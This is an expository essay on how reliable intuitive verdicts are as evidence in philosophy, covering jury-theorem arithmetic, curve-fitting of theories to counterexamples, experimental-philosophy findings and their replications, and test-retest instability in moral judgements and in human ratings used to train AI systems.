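If judges are independent, adding more of them makes the majority verdict much more reliable. The classic result is Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785 and which Laplace first proved formally in 1812 (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2011, *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises*). The theorem assumes that each member of the group has a better than 0.5 chance of judging correctly and that the members' judgements are independent (List and Pettit 2003, *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*). If the members are also equally accurate, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. With judges who are right 67 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 75 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven 88 per cent, and a majority of 101 more than 99.9 per cent. *Voting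 in Search of the Public Good* describes versions in which only the average accuracy has to be a little above chance.

Both assumptions can fail. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority verdict becomes almost certain to be wrong as the group grows. If one question in five misleads most people, as in the example above, the majority of a very large group will be right on the other four and wrong on the fifth, so its accuracy approaches 80 per cent rather than 100.

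In *Why so negative?*, Talbot uses probabilistic tools to defend armchair philosophy, in which philosophers theorise from intuitions without running surveys, against empirical criticism. He argues that the practice makes sense under a wide range of plausible assumptions, and that philosophers are quite plausibly in such a situation now. He also thinks critics can use the same tools to work out what their experiments would have to show. In the jury model, for example, showing disagreement would not be enough, because ten independent judges who are each right 67 per cent of the time will on average include three or four who get the answer wrong, and their majority is still good evidence. A critic would have to show that the judges do no better than chance, or that they share so many of their errors that adding judges barely helps.

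Philosophers probably do not meet the independence condition, because they train in the same departments and often first read a case alongside its author's verdict. Their near-unanimity about Wanda also fits the model poorly. Twenty independent judges who are each right 67 per cent of the time would all give the right answer only about once in 3,000 questions. When nearly everyone agrees, either the case is much easier than a 67 per cent success rate implies, or something other than the truth of the verdict is producing the agreement.

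### Fitting a theory to the verdicts

Philosophers usually want a theory that covers many cases, and a theory that matches most verdicts may clash with a few. In *Why Health Is Not Special*, Hanson (2002) compares choosing a theory to drawing a curve through scattered points on a graph. The points are moral intuitions about particular cases, and the curves are sets of moral principles. A complicated enough curve can pass through every point, but it will overfit the data, meaning that some of its bends will follow errors instead of the underlying pattern.

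Hanson scores each candidate set of principles by multiplying its likelihood by its prior. The likelihood is how probable the whole set of intuitions would be if the principles were true and intuitions went wrong in some specified way. The prior is how plausible the principles are before we consider the intuitions, and it usually favours simpler candidates. He concludes that the larger we expect the errors to be, the more we should tend to prefer the simpler of two curves, because large errors create bumps of their own and make the real ones harder to see. On his account, reflective equilibrium is the result of this kind of search.

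Six cases are enough to show how the weight of a noisy verdict is calculated. Under a simple rule, justified true belief is knowledge. A more complicated rule also requires that the belief not be true by luck.

| Case | Simple rule | Complicated rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann reads the time from a working clock | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Ben guesses the time and happens to be right | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
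| Carla reads the time from a clock that is an hour slow | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Dev remembers what he had for breakfast | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Ella believes a horoscope that happens to come true | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Wanda reads the correct time from a stopped clock | Knows | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |

The simple rule conflicts with one of the six verdicts, and the complicated rule matches them all. If each verdict has an independent 67 per cent chance of being right, the probability of getting these six verdicts is 0.67⁶, or 0.090, on the complicated rule and 0.67⁵ × 0.33, or 0.045, on the simple rule. The verdicts therefore favour the complicated rule by about 2 to 1, entirely because of the verdict on Wanda, since the rules agree about everyone else. Anyone who started out thinking the simple rule more than twice as probable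 as its rival should keep it and treat the verdict on Wanda as a mistake. If verdicts are right 95 per cent of the time, the simple rule would have to start out more than 19 times as probable as its rival, and at 99 per cent, more than 99 times.

At 67 per cent accuracy, even the true theory would match all six verdicts only 9 per cent of the time, and on average it would miss two. Williamson (2023) calls a related danger "error-fragility" in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*. If philosophers test a true theory on a hundred cases and judge each one with 95 per cent accuracy, the chance that they find no false counterexamples is 0.6 per cent, assuming independent errors.

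More judges can change the result for the simple rule if they are independent enough. Suppose a philosopher starts out favouring the rule by 5 to 1, and ten judges then decide by seven to three that Wanda doesn't know the time. If the judges are independent, the likelihood ratio against the rule is 17, and its probability falls to 23 per cent. If the ratio is discounted to 2.75 because the judges are not fully independent, the rule keeps a probability of 65 per cent.

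She might hope to strengthen the case against it by inventing more stories, such as a stopped calendar or a broken thermometer that happens to be right. Beckstead considers this reply in ethics, where a critic can produce endless variations on a counterexample and say that the theory misses a whole section of the curve. He agrees that this would be strong evidence if the errors were independent. Three stories would then give a ratio of about 8. But if one misleading feature produces all the verdicts, the extra stories add essentially nothing and the ratio stays at about 2. This is why a varied set of counterexamples is stronger evidence, as Climenhaga noted.

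Beckstead also argues that confidence in a theory should depend on the total evidence, not only on the reliability of the process that produced a counterexample to it. Suppose that process is right 60 per cent of the time. If the counterexample were the only evidence, nobody should have more than 40 per cent confidence in the theory. But if the theory fits a great deal of other data and no comparable rival does, the total evidence can make the counterexample itself improbable. *Don't Believe the Hype* (2015) points out that a counterexample establishes only that either the theory is false or intuitive judgement about such cases is not a good way to find the truth. The prior and the likelihood ratio determine how probable each of these is.

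### Could knowledge be justified true belief after all?

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, thinks it is possible, "although perhaps not likely", that philosophers should keep the simple rule and give up the verdict. Most people feel it is wrong to punish an innocent person even when this would produce the most good, but he notes that philosophers rarely regard this feeling as immediately fatal to utilitarianism. In the theory of knowledge, by contrast, they have dropped interesting theories because of a single case.

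Weatherson judges a theory by four tests. It should have few counterexamples, especially strong ones. It should have no unacceptable theoretical consequences. It should pick out something theoretically significant and explain it in significant terms. And it should be simple. He thinks the justified-true-belief theory does badly on the first test but seems to beat its rivals on the other three. A theory's defender can also strengthen the case by explaining why the contrary intuition is tempting. For example, Gilbert Ryle thought that a morally neutral act such as scratching one's head was neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice replied that such an act is voluntary, but that saying so sounds odd when nobody has a reason to raise the matter.

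Weatherson's reason for overriding the intuition about Gettier cases concerns meaning rather than noise, and he assumes for the sake of argument that everyone involved shares the intuition. He suggests that a word tends to refer to a natural property, one that marks a real division in the world, even if speakers' verdicts depart from it in some cases. Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, doubts that philosophers could use naturalness as a test. It is hard to say, for instance, whether justified true belief is a more natural property than true belief produced by a reliable process.

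Weinberg instead takes up Hanson's argument, with the motto "more noise means simpler curves". He believes experiments have found enough instability in verdicts about knowledge, especially in Gettier cases, to make the simple rule a serious possibility. He does not endorse it, because philosophers have no way to decide how much fit to give up for simplicity. Scientists can use tools such as the Akaike information criterion, which in effect allows a model an extra adjustable parameter only if the parameter makes the data more than e (about 2.72) times as probable. If we count the ban on luck as one parameter, the single verdict on Wanda does not justify adding it, because its ratio is only 2. Ten independent judges who split seven to three give a ratio of 17, which easily justifies it, and ten correlated judges give 2.75, which barely does. But nobody knows how to count the parameters in a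 theory of knowledge, or how to measure its fit to all the verdicts people might give.

In *Parsimony and Overfitting*, McIntyre (2026) raises a more basic objection. He accepts that simplicity protects scientists from fitting their models to noise, but argues that unreliable intuitions typically reflect systematic bias, which simplicity does not reduce. This seems right for any bias that affects all the verdicts in the same way. If everyone overrates the claims of their own group, the rule "favour your own group" is simple and fits the verdicts very well. The objection applies only partly to Beckstead's position, because he concludes that biased and correlated errors should make us rely more on all our prior beliefs, including background theories and hunches as well as any preference for simplicity. But if those beliefs come from the same biased source, relying on them more will not help.

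Hanson's own example suggests another way to respond to bias: identify the suspect verdicts and give them less weight. He argues that our intuitions about health care evolved partly because caring for the sick showed loyalty to allies, and that we are largely unaware of this. He therefore recommends fitting moral principles mainly to intuitions about other matters, then applying those principles to health. This requires a reason to trust the other intuitions more and a correct account of where the suspect ones came from. Hanson admits that no account of how human health-care behaviour evolved is widely accepted.

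### How far to trust the numbers

All of these calculations need a figure for accuracy, which nobody can estimate without known answers. Yang and colleagues could estimate it only because they had created the differences in quality themselves. Agreement between judges doesn't show how accurate they are. Two independent judges will agree on about 56 per cent of questions whether each is right 67 per cent of the time or only 33 per cent. Two judges who do no better than a coin toss will also agree that often if their verdicts have a correlation of about 0.12. For Wanda's case, we can at best try a range of accuracies. The ratio is 1.2 if accuracy is 55 per cent and 19 if it is 95 per cent, a range wide enough to support opposite conclusions about the simple rule.

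Treating a verdict as a settled judgement plus random error may also be a mistake. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tests this assumption on the moral choices of 28 people. Everyone's choices fitted a model in which each person has one consistent ranking of the options and sometimes departs from it at random, although a version with tighter limits on the error rate did poorly. Everyone's choices also fitted a model in which the preferences themselves are uncertain. If that model is correct, some of the variation in a person's choices reflects uncertainty about what matters more, and averaging it away would discard information.

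A single accuracy figure can also hide large differences between cases. Suppose people are right 99 per cent of the time about ordinary cases and 35 per cent of the time about strange ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is again 67 per cent. But a verdict on an ordinary case has a ratio of 99, while a verdict on a strange one has a ratio of about 0.5, which makes it weak evidence for the opposite verdict. Weinberg suspects that Gettier cases are among the strange ones, because people rarely have to judge beliefs that are justified but true by accident.

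Beckstead likewise allows that some counterexamples can justify rejecting a theory that otherwise works well. His example, from Derek Parfit, targets average utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better if people are better off on average. In Hell One, some people suffer terribly. Hell Two contains the same suffering and many additional people who suffer slightly less. The average is higher in Hell Two, so the theory implies that it is better. Beckstead thinks this counterexample is especially strong because the theory's supporters never intended this result, they had been thinking about people with good lives, and almost everyone is sure that adding people with bad lives makes things worse. If the verdict is 99 per cent reliable, someone who had favoured average utilitarianism by 5 to 1 should now give it a probability of about 5 per cent. But we cannot tell from confidence alone which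 verdicts are this reliable, since, as Beckstead stresses, people in the past were very confident of moral views that were badly wrong, including their views about slavery.

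## Do irrelevant factors change verdicts on philosophical cases?

Experiments can show that some verdicts are untrustworthy even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose that people who read about Wanda before lunch say that she knows the time, while similar people who read about her after lunch say that she doesn't. One group must be wrong, and we can tell this without a finished theory of knowledge. Experimental philosophers have looked for effects of this kind since about 2001, and some of them use the results to argue against the method of cases:

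1. People's verdicts on philosophical cases vary with factors that have nothing to do with whether the verdicts are true, such as where a person comes from or which case she read first.
2. Verdicts that vary in this way are unreliable, in the philosophers' sense that they are not true often enough to serve as evidence.
3. Philosophers should therefore restrict the method of cases or give it up.

Sytsma and colleagues call this the restrictionist challenge. Some of its supporters would restrict the method only moderately, while others, including Machery, draw more radical conclusions.

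Weinberg and Joshua Alexander distinguish heterogeneity, where different groups of people give different verdicts on a case, from instability, where verdicts depend on how the researcher presents the case. Sosa's suggestion that people have different concepts of knowledge might explain heterogeneity. But as Horvath points out, it doesn't plausibly explain order effects, since a person's concept of knowledge presumably stays the same from one page of a questionnaire to the next.

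### The early experiments

Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich began by testing whether verdicts vary with culture. For a 2001 paper, they gave short stories to undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey and asked whether the main character "really knows" something or "only believes" it. One story was a new Gettier case. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so he thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that the Buick has been stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American.

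Another was the Truetemp case, which Keith Lehrer devised as a counterexample to reliabilism, roughly the theory that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. A falling rock knocks Charles out and rewires his brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right. He doesn't know this has happened. A few weeks later he comes to believe, correctly, that it is 71 degrees in his room. In a variant, the elders of John's community have scientists rewire his brain in the same way.

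| Students who said "really knows" | Western | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob and the Buick** | 17 of 66 (26%) | 13 of 23 (57%) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| **Charles and the rock** | 61 of 189 (32%) | 3 of 25 (12%) | not reported |
| **John and the elders** | 77 of 217 (35%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | not reported |

The East Asian students applied the word "know" more often than the Western students to Bob and less often to Charles, so they were not simply more willing to use it. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich had reason to expect both results from earlier psychological research. It suggested that East Asians rely more on similarity when they classify things, and Bob's belief closely resembles ordinary knowledge. It also suggested that they care more about community, and the gap over Charles was no longer significant when the elders had arranged the rewiring.

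These results were striking, but they came from very few people. Of the 23 East Asian students, 13 (57 per cent) credited Bob with knowledge. If two of those 13 had answered differently, the majority would have gone the other way. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 37 to 74 per cent.

Three years later, Machery, Mallon and colleagues published their survey about Gödel and Schmidt. Western participants were almost twice as likely as East Asian ones to give Kripke's answer, that John is talking about Gödel. Most East Asian participants chose Schmidt.

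Stacey Swain, Alexander and Weinberg tested whether the order of cases affects verdicts in 2008, again with the Truetemp case. People who first read about a character who clearly has knowledge were less willing to say that Charles knows the temperature, while those who first read about a character who clearly lacks it were more willing. Charles's situation was the same for everyone, so only the contrast with the earlier story could explain the difference.

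Psychologists found similar effects in trolley cases. In one case, Switch, diverting the trolley would kill one person instead of five. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy bystander off a bridge into the trolley's path. In a 2009 experiment, Tania Lombrozo had 112 people rate how permissible these actions are. Half read Switch first and half read Push first, and the order accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in their ratings. In other experiments on moral dilemmas, the figure has ranged from under 1 per cent to 24 per cent. An earlier case can make people stricter about a later one, but rarely makes them more lenient.

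Some experiments tried to influence moral judgement through disgust. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, then had them read stories that contained it. In one story, a student representative named Dan picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students, and some participants condemned him. Other researchers induced disgust with a foul-smelling spray, a bitter drink or a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a man falls into a toilet.

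### Which results survived replication?

Later researchers repeated many of these experiments, usually with more people. The cultural difference over Bob and the Buick did not replicate. Kim and Yuan found no evidence of it in 2015, and FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records their study as a failure to replicate. Seyedsayamdost repeated the test that year with data from four sources, two online and two in person. Machery himself led larger cross-cultural studies, published in 2017. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021) lists all of these among the studies that seem to overturn the original claim, and adds that Seyedsayamdost's results also count against the cultural difference over Truetemp.

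The order effect in the Truetemp case has fared no better. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, whose subtitle is *Failed Replications of Swain et al. (2008)*, describes the original finding as a typical example of priming, in which one stimulus affects how people perceive or evaluate the next. (*The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) concerns this one case, so its results do not count against order effects in trolley cases.)

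The cultural difference over the Gödel story has held up, but it is smaller than it first appeared. Van Dongen and colleagues combined the existing studies in a meta-analysis, and Knobe reanalysed their data. On the Gödel story, slightly more than half of Western participants and slightly less than half of Asian participants give Kripke's answer. Across all the stories researchers have used to test theories of reference, the figures are 56 and 45 per cent. Some of the other stories produce a smaller gap in the same direction, some produce none, and a few produce a gap in the opposite direction. The original result may therefore have had something to do with the Gödel story itself, which is also about a man who takes credit for somebody else's work.

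Even the reduced result is awkward for philosophers of language. Nearly all of them side with Kripke about Gödel, yet people in both groups divide almost evenly. The early study had made this look like a disagreement between cultures, but most of the disagreement is between people from the same culture. (Some of it may come from the ambiguity of "talking about", which Heck noted.)

The evidence is weakest for disgust. Researchers report the size of such effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In one experiment, people watched a disgusting scene from *Trainspotting* and then either washed their hands or did not, and the two groups' moral judgements differed by a *d* of 0.85. In a larger replication, *d* was 0.01. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 51 studies of disgust, with 5,102 participants, and found an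 average *d* of 0.11. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen control about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if disgust had no effect. But researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that does not, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the average fell to −0.01.

These failures are not typical of experimental philosophy, because most experimenters in the field change the words of a story rather than surroundings such as the smell of the room. Knobe reports that a project led by Florian Cova repeated a set of studies that changed the story, and 90 per cent of them replicated, compared with 25 per cent in a similar project in social psychology. He finds that almost none of the repeated experiments on surroundings have replicated. Horvath is therefore also right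 that most experiments in the field replicate fairly well, but the high overall rate does not help a critic who needs evidence that irrelevant factors influence verdicts.

### Knobe, Machery and Stich on stability

Knobe concludes that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across both demographic groups and situations. He says he would have wrongly predicted a large effect in every experiment he reviews, and that he has no idea why the effects are missing.

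Knobe counts an intuition as stable if groups of people who answer exactly the same question split in similar proportions, however much the people within each group disagree. The researcher can compare different groups of people or change something in their surroundings. For example, Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues described a deterministic universe, in which earlier events completely determine everything that happens, and asked people around the world whether anyone there could have free will. Overall, 47 per cent said yes and 53 per cent said no, with no significant difference between world regions. Knobe calls this stable, but he also notes that if the question has one right answer, about half of the participants got it wrong.

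Sytsma and colleagues would allow the same result to count as heterogeneity, because they extend the term to cases on which people in a single group disagree. (Weinberg and Alexander call such cases "inconclusive".) Researchers also use different terms for the result of an experiment published in 2007. Nichols and Knobe described a deterministic universe and asked some participants whether anyone in it could be fully morally responsible for their actions. Most said no. Other participants read about Bill, who lives in that universe and kills his wife and children, and most of them said that he was fully morally responsible. Sytsma and colleagues give this as an example of instability, because people's verdicts depend on how concretely the researcher describes the situation. Knobe calls it inconsistency, because the two groups answered different questions. Whichever term is used, the two majority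 answers cannot both be true.

Knobe can therefore accept that many intuitions are false. He argues that people in different places seem to find the same problems confusing, in much the same way. Sex also makes little difference. Adleberg and colleagues tested 14 cases in which other researchers had suspected a difference between men and women, and found a difference in only one, about whether a person could be a brain in a vat.

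Machery and Stich disagree with Knobe about the evidence. In *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, published on Daily Nous, they report identifying 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that found demographic differences in philosophical intuitions. They worry that philosophers who read Knobe will assume that the intuitions of educated, white, wealthy Westerners are shared by people in general.

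Knobe replies that many of the studies on their list concern personality and ways of thinking, not culture, sex or age. He accepts that verdicts can vary with these traits. When he reanalysed Hannikainen's data, 42 per cent of the people with the lowest scores on a test of reflective thinking said that free will is impossible in a deterministic universe, compared with 63 per cent of those with the highest. But he thinks such a correlation might give philosophers a reason to trust one answer more than the other, so he would not group it with the effect of an accident of birth.

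A count of 90 studies is hard to interpret without knowing how many researchers looked for differences and found none, or how large the differences were. The count does show that demographic differences sometimes occur, but Knobe accepts this and says that the differences over Gödel and over brains in vats are real. Most of the disagreement is about how common such cases are and which differences between people to count.

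Sytsma and colleagues point out that the restrictionist challenge may need only a few confirmed examples. If philosophers cannot tell before testing which cases vary, every untested case is under some suspicion. But how much suspicion depends on the proportion of cases that vary. If it is one in 14, as in the study by Adleberg and colleagues, a philosopher who picks an untested case from a similar set has about a 7 per cent chance of picking one that varies. If it is half, the chance is 50 per cent. Philosophers may also have some warning. In the experiments on order, people tend to keep their verdicts on clear cases and change them on marginal ones, so a philosopher can be more careful when a case strikes her as difficult.

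Even stable verdicts could be wrong. In Knobe's 2003 experiment, a company chairman approves a new programme to make money. He knows it will also harm the environment and says he doesn't care. Most participants (82 per cent) said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme helped the environment instead, and he cared just as little, 77 per cent said he did not help it intentionally. Researchers have found the same pattern in other cultures and in young children. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake. If it is, almost everybody makes it, so comparing groups will not reveal it.

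### How many verdicts does an effect change?

A statistically significant effect can still alter few verdicts, because significance depends on sample size as well as effect size. Suppose that 1,000 people read one version of a story and 50 per cent approve of the character's action, while another 1,000 read an equivalent version and 55 per cent approve. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 3 per cent of the time, so it would count as significant by most journals' standards. But 95 per cent of people might have given the same verdict on either version. In 2016, Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued that the effects in published experiments on moral intuitions may be too small to support the challenge.

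The effect is much larger in the "Asian disease" problem. Participants choose between two treatments for a disease that threatens 600 people. Treatment A would certainly save 200 of them. Treatment B has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. *Intuitions about moral relevance* (Dabbagh 2021) reports the standard figures, in which 72 per cent chose A when researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, but only 22 per cent did when researchers described the same outcomes as deaths.

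Each participant in such an experiment sees only one wording, so researchers cannot observe who would have switched. They can only work out limits. If a proportion *p* chooses A under one wording and *q* under the other, the share of people who would switch is at least the difference between *p* and *q*. It is at most *p* + *q* or 2 − *p* − *q*, whichever is smaller. The two results also limit how accurate people can be. If the same answer is right under both wordings, and each wording is used equally often, the average share of right answers cannot exceed the figure in the last column:

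| Choose A (first wording) | Choose A (second wording) | Fewest who would switch | Most who would switch | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **72%** | 22% | 50% | 94% | 53% |
| **60%** | 50% | 10% | 90% | 55% |
| **90%** | 80% | 10% | 30% | 85% |

The wording moves the average by ten points in both of the lower rows. In the bottom row, most people give the same answer whichever wording they read, and if that answer is right, their verdicts are still good evidence. In the middle row, as many as nine people in ten could switch, because changes in opposite directions would mostly cancel out in the average. Even if far fewer would switch, the verdicts are poor evidence because people are almost evenly split.

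Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers cannot accurately measure the extent of framing effects by comparing different people. They tested four types of moral framing effect by giving each person both versions of a dilemma, and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. Their conclusion allows that framing may leave other moral judgements unchanged. A person may also give different answers to the same question on two occasions for no identifiable reason, so researchers have to separate this noise from the effect of the wording.

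Landy has since found that verdicts can change depending on whether people judge two actions separately or together. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with a total of 719 people. In one comparison, a character either kills one person directly to save many others, or kills one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save only a few. People who judged each action separately rated the direct killing as worse, but when people judged the two together, they judged the indirect killing to be worse.

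This reversal may occur because readers who see both actions are better informed. It is hard to judge how much good it does to save "many" people without something to compare it with, and the second action supplies the comparison. But Landy and colleagues also found reversals between different ways of answering. People's answers favoured the direct killing more often in a matching task, where they adjusted one option until the two seemed equal, than when they chose between the actions or rated them. Extra information is a less convincing explanation here, because all of these participants had both actions to consider. Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct a moral judgement on the spot, to suit the task, as they do with consumer preferences.

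Other moral judgements seem much steadier. In 2018 James Andow asked people whether the fact that pushing the bystander would kill an innocent person counts against doing it, rather than whether pushing is permissible. Changing the order of the dilemmas or switching between "you" and a named character had little or no effect on their answers. In one experiment, though, only 72 per cent agreed that the death counts against pushing. Dabbagh suspected that some of the others thought they were being asked for an overall verdict. When he made the wording clearer, agreement rose to about 90 per cent, roughly the proportion who correctly answered a simple puzzle about which of three people is the shortest.

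Dabbagh thinks this supports moral intuitionists, who hold that we can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. It is less useful to a philosopher who wants to refute a theory. A utilitarian also thinks the bystander's death counts against pushing him, but believes the five other deaths count for more. To decide whether she is right, we need a verdict on the overall choice, and those are the verdicts that show order effects.

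### Does a changed verdict show unreliability?

Reading one case can teach a person something about the next, so a change of verdict need not be an error. Someone who condemns Push may then notice that Switch also involves killing one person to save five, and become less sure that Switch is permissible. She has been consistent and may have reasoned well. If she had read Switch first, she would have approved of it before considering Push.

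Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that the case against intuitions from order effects depends on an ambiguity. To see the problem, we can distinguish two things that an experiment might find:

- **Verdicts depend on what people have already read.** There is good evidence for this, but it does not show that people are unreliable, because learning has the same effect.
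- **People who have read all the same cases still disagree because they read them in a different order.** This is harder to defend as a response to the evidence, but there is much less proof that it happens.

In a typical experiment, participants who read Switch before Push judge Switch without having seen Push. Those who read the cases in the opposite order have both in mind when they judge Switch. Any difference between the two groups' verdicts on Switch might disappear if the first group could revise their answers. To show that order has a lasting influence, experimenters should let everyone read all the cases before asking for final verdicts.

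Learning does not explain all of these effects. Participants in the Truetemp experiment seemed to be responding to a contrast, since they were less inclined to say Charles had knowledge after reading a clear case of knowledge, and more inclined to say so after a clear case of ignorance. It is hard to see what either story could have taught them about Charles. And people who understand both "200 will live" and "400 will die" learn nothing about the disease when one description replaces the other.

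Horne and Livengood also argue that, even if order has a lasting influence, any principle strong enough to discredit intuitions because order affects them would also discredit perception, memory, testimony and deliberate reasoning, which order affects too. If you put one hand in cold water and the other in hot water, then move both to lukewarm water, it will feel warm to the first hand and cool to the second. We conclude that touch is a bad guide to temperature just after a contrast, not that it is worthless, and we use a thermometer if the exact temperature matters.

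This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a single irrelevant influence discredits a whole source of evidence. It is weaker against a critic who wants to restrict the method of cases in particular areas. A philosopher who finds that people's verdicts on Switch depend on what they read beforehand has no equivalent of the thermometer, and she may not know which order, if either, produces the right answer. But if people condemn Push whatever they read first, while their verdicts on Switch vary, she has a reason to put more weight on their verdicts on Push.

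## Would the same person, or another, give the same verdict again?

People sometimes change their verdict even when the wording of the question and what comes before it stay the same. To find out how often, researchers can ask the same people the same question twice, far enough apart for them to forget their first answer. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren describes such a study, which he ran with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. They gave people six dilemmas in which a character could save five lives by causing one death, and asked on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it. The same people answered again about a week later, and most of them a third time a week after that. The researchers renamed the characters in the second round to make the stories harder to recognise.

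The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the first ratings predict the second perfectly and 0 that they don't help at all. Forty-nine per cent of the ratings changed, by an average of two points. On average, 14 per cent of the people who judged a dilemma crossed the middle of the scale, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Few of these people can have been staying close to the midpoint, because their ratings moved by more than three and a half points on average.

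A reversal rate, like a framing effect, sets an upper limit on accuracy. If each dilemma has a right answer and 14 per cent of pairs conflict, at least 7 per cent of the answers must be wrong, so average accuracy cannot exceed 93 per cent. It could be much lower, because giving the same wrong answer twice does not count as a reversal.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested three explanations that would make the changes less worrying:

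- **The dilemmas are unusually hard.** They compared their correlation with those for other moral questionnaires, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and the dilemmas did not stand out. This comparison is rough, because the other studies used different scales and intervals.
- **People felt surer the second time.** If so, their ratings should have become more extreme. But when a rating changed without reaching or crossing the midpoint, it became more extreme only 45 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.
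- **People changed their minds for good reasons.** A person who has found a good reason should stick to the new answer. Instead, those who had changed sides once were more likely than others to change again. Only 16 per cent of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes of side.

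Carelessness may explain some of the reversals, since a person can misread a dilemma or click the wrong end of the scale. A philosopher thinking about her own example is unlikely to make that kind of mistake. But if the verdicts themselves vary from week to week, she cannot detect the problem by consulting her intuition once.

### Changing one's mind about kidneys

Some researchers hope to train AI systems on people's moral judgements, for instance to help decide who should receive a scarce kidney. They usually survey each person only once. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) invited people to up to five sessions over about two weeks, and analysed the responses of the 404 who completed at least three. In each session, participants chose 60 times which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including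 their time on the waiting list, number of dependent children, record of violent crime and expected gain in years of life. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled each time.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the considerations were evenly balanced. Two earlier studies by some of the same researchers, with fewer than 50 people in each, found rates of about 10 to 18 per cent for controversial choices.

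These percentages are not directly comparable with the 14 per cent for the dilemmas. Someone who picks Patient A nine times and Patient B once has departed from her usual answer 10 per cent of the time. But if we choose two of her ten answers at random, the chance that they conflict is 20 per cent, because 9 of the 45 possible pairs include her one choice of Patient B.

Keswani and colleagues also wanted to know whether people's priorities had changed or only their answers. For each person and session, they fitted a simple statistical model that estimates how much weight the person gives to each feature. They then had the models from different sessions predict the same 10,000 random choices and measured how far the predictions agreed beyond chance. Agreement declined slightly as the time between sessions increased. Splitting the participants at the median on each measure produced four groups:

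| Answers to repeated choices | Models from different sessions | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady** | Similar | 147 | Began with few considerations and came to rely on fewer |
| **Steady** | Different | 49 | Began with more considerations and came to rely on fewer |
| **Unsteady** | Similar | 55 | Kept weighing many considerations, with little change |
| **Unsteady** | Different | 153 | Weighed many considerations and kept changing their relative importance |

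The bottom row could reflect a change in moral values, but noise could produce the same pattern. Each model is estimated from only 60 answers, so if someone answers erratically, the estimated weights will vary even if her priorities stay fixed. People with unsteady answers did tend to have unsteady models (the correlation was 0.65). The top two rows are also ambiguous, because people who come to rely on fewer considerations may have worked out what matters most to them, or they may be tired. As Keswani and colleagues concede, records of choices rarely show why a particular person changed.

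The reason a person's verdict changes matters to a developer. If she has thought the question through and changed her mind, an AI system should follow her later answers. If she has become tired, it should probably follow the earlier ones. If she has no settled view, perhaps it should follow neither.

Instability also makes people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, its error rate averaged 16 percentage points higher for the group in the bottom row than for the one in the top row. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of someone's priorities cannot predict her random departures from them. But in three of four tests, the error for the most unstable group also grew with the number of choices since training. Random departures at a constant rate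 would not cause this, so either these people's priorities were drifting or they were becoming more careless.

### Repeated ratings of chatbot replies

Developers rarely ask a rater to judge the same output twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for similar items that the same person happened to have rated. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies out of 100. In PluriHarms, people scored requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers found similar items using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and they called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

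By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent (20 per cent), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent). Neither figure is a clean retest rate. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, only 65 involved exactly the same prompt and reply, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. (A wider count of PRISM puts the rate at about 55 per cent, but it seems to include different replies to the same prompt, which a person may quite properly score differently.)

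The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues considered the two requests equivalent in three pairs, but in the other four they thought one request was more harmful, so a careful rater should have given it a higher score. The 36 per cent figure includes large gaps in both kinds of pair. A closer analysis found that in 17 per cent of ratings of the equivalent pairs, the two scores were more than 30 points apart. In the other four pairs, people scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher 8 per cent of the time. Together, these clear failures make up 78 of the 673 ratings, or 12 per cent.

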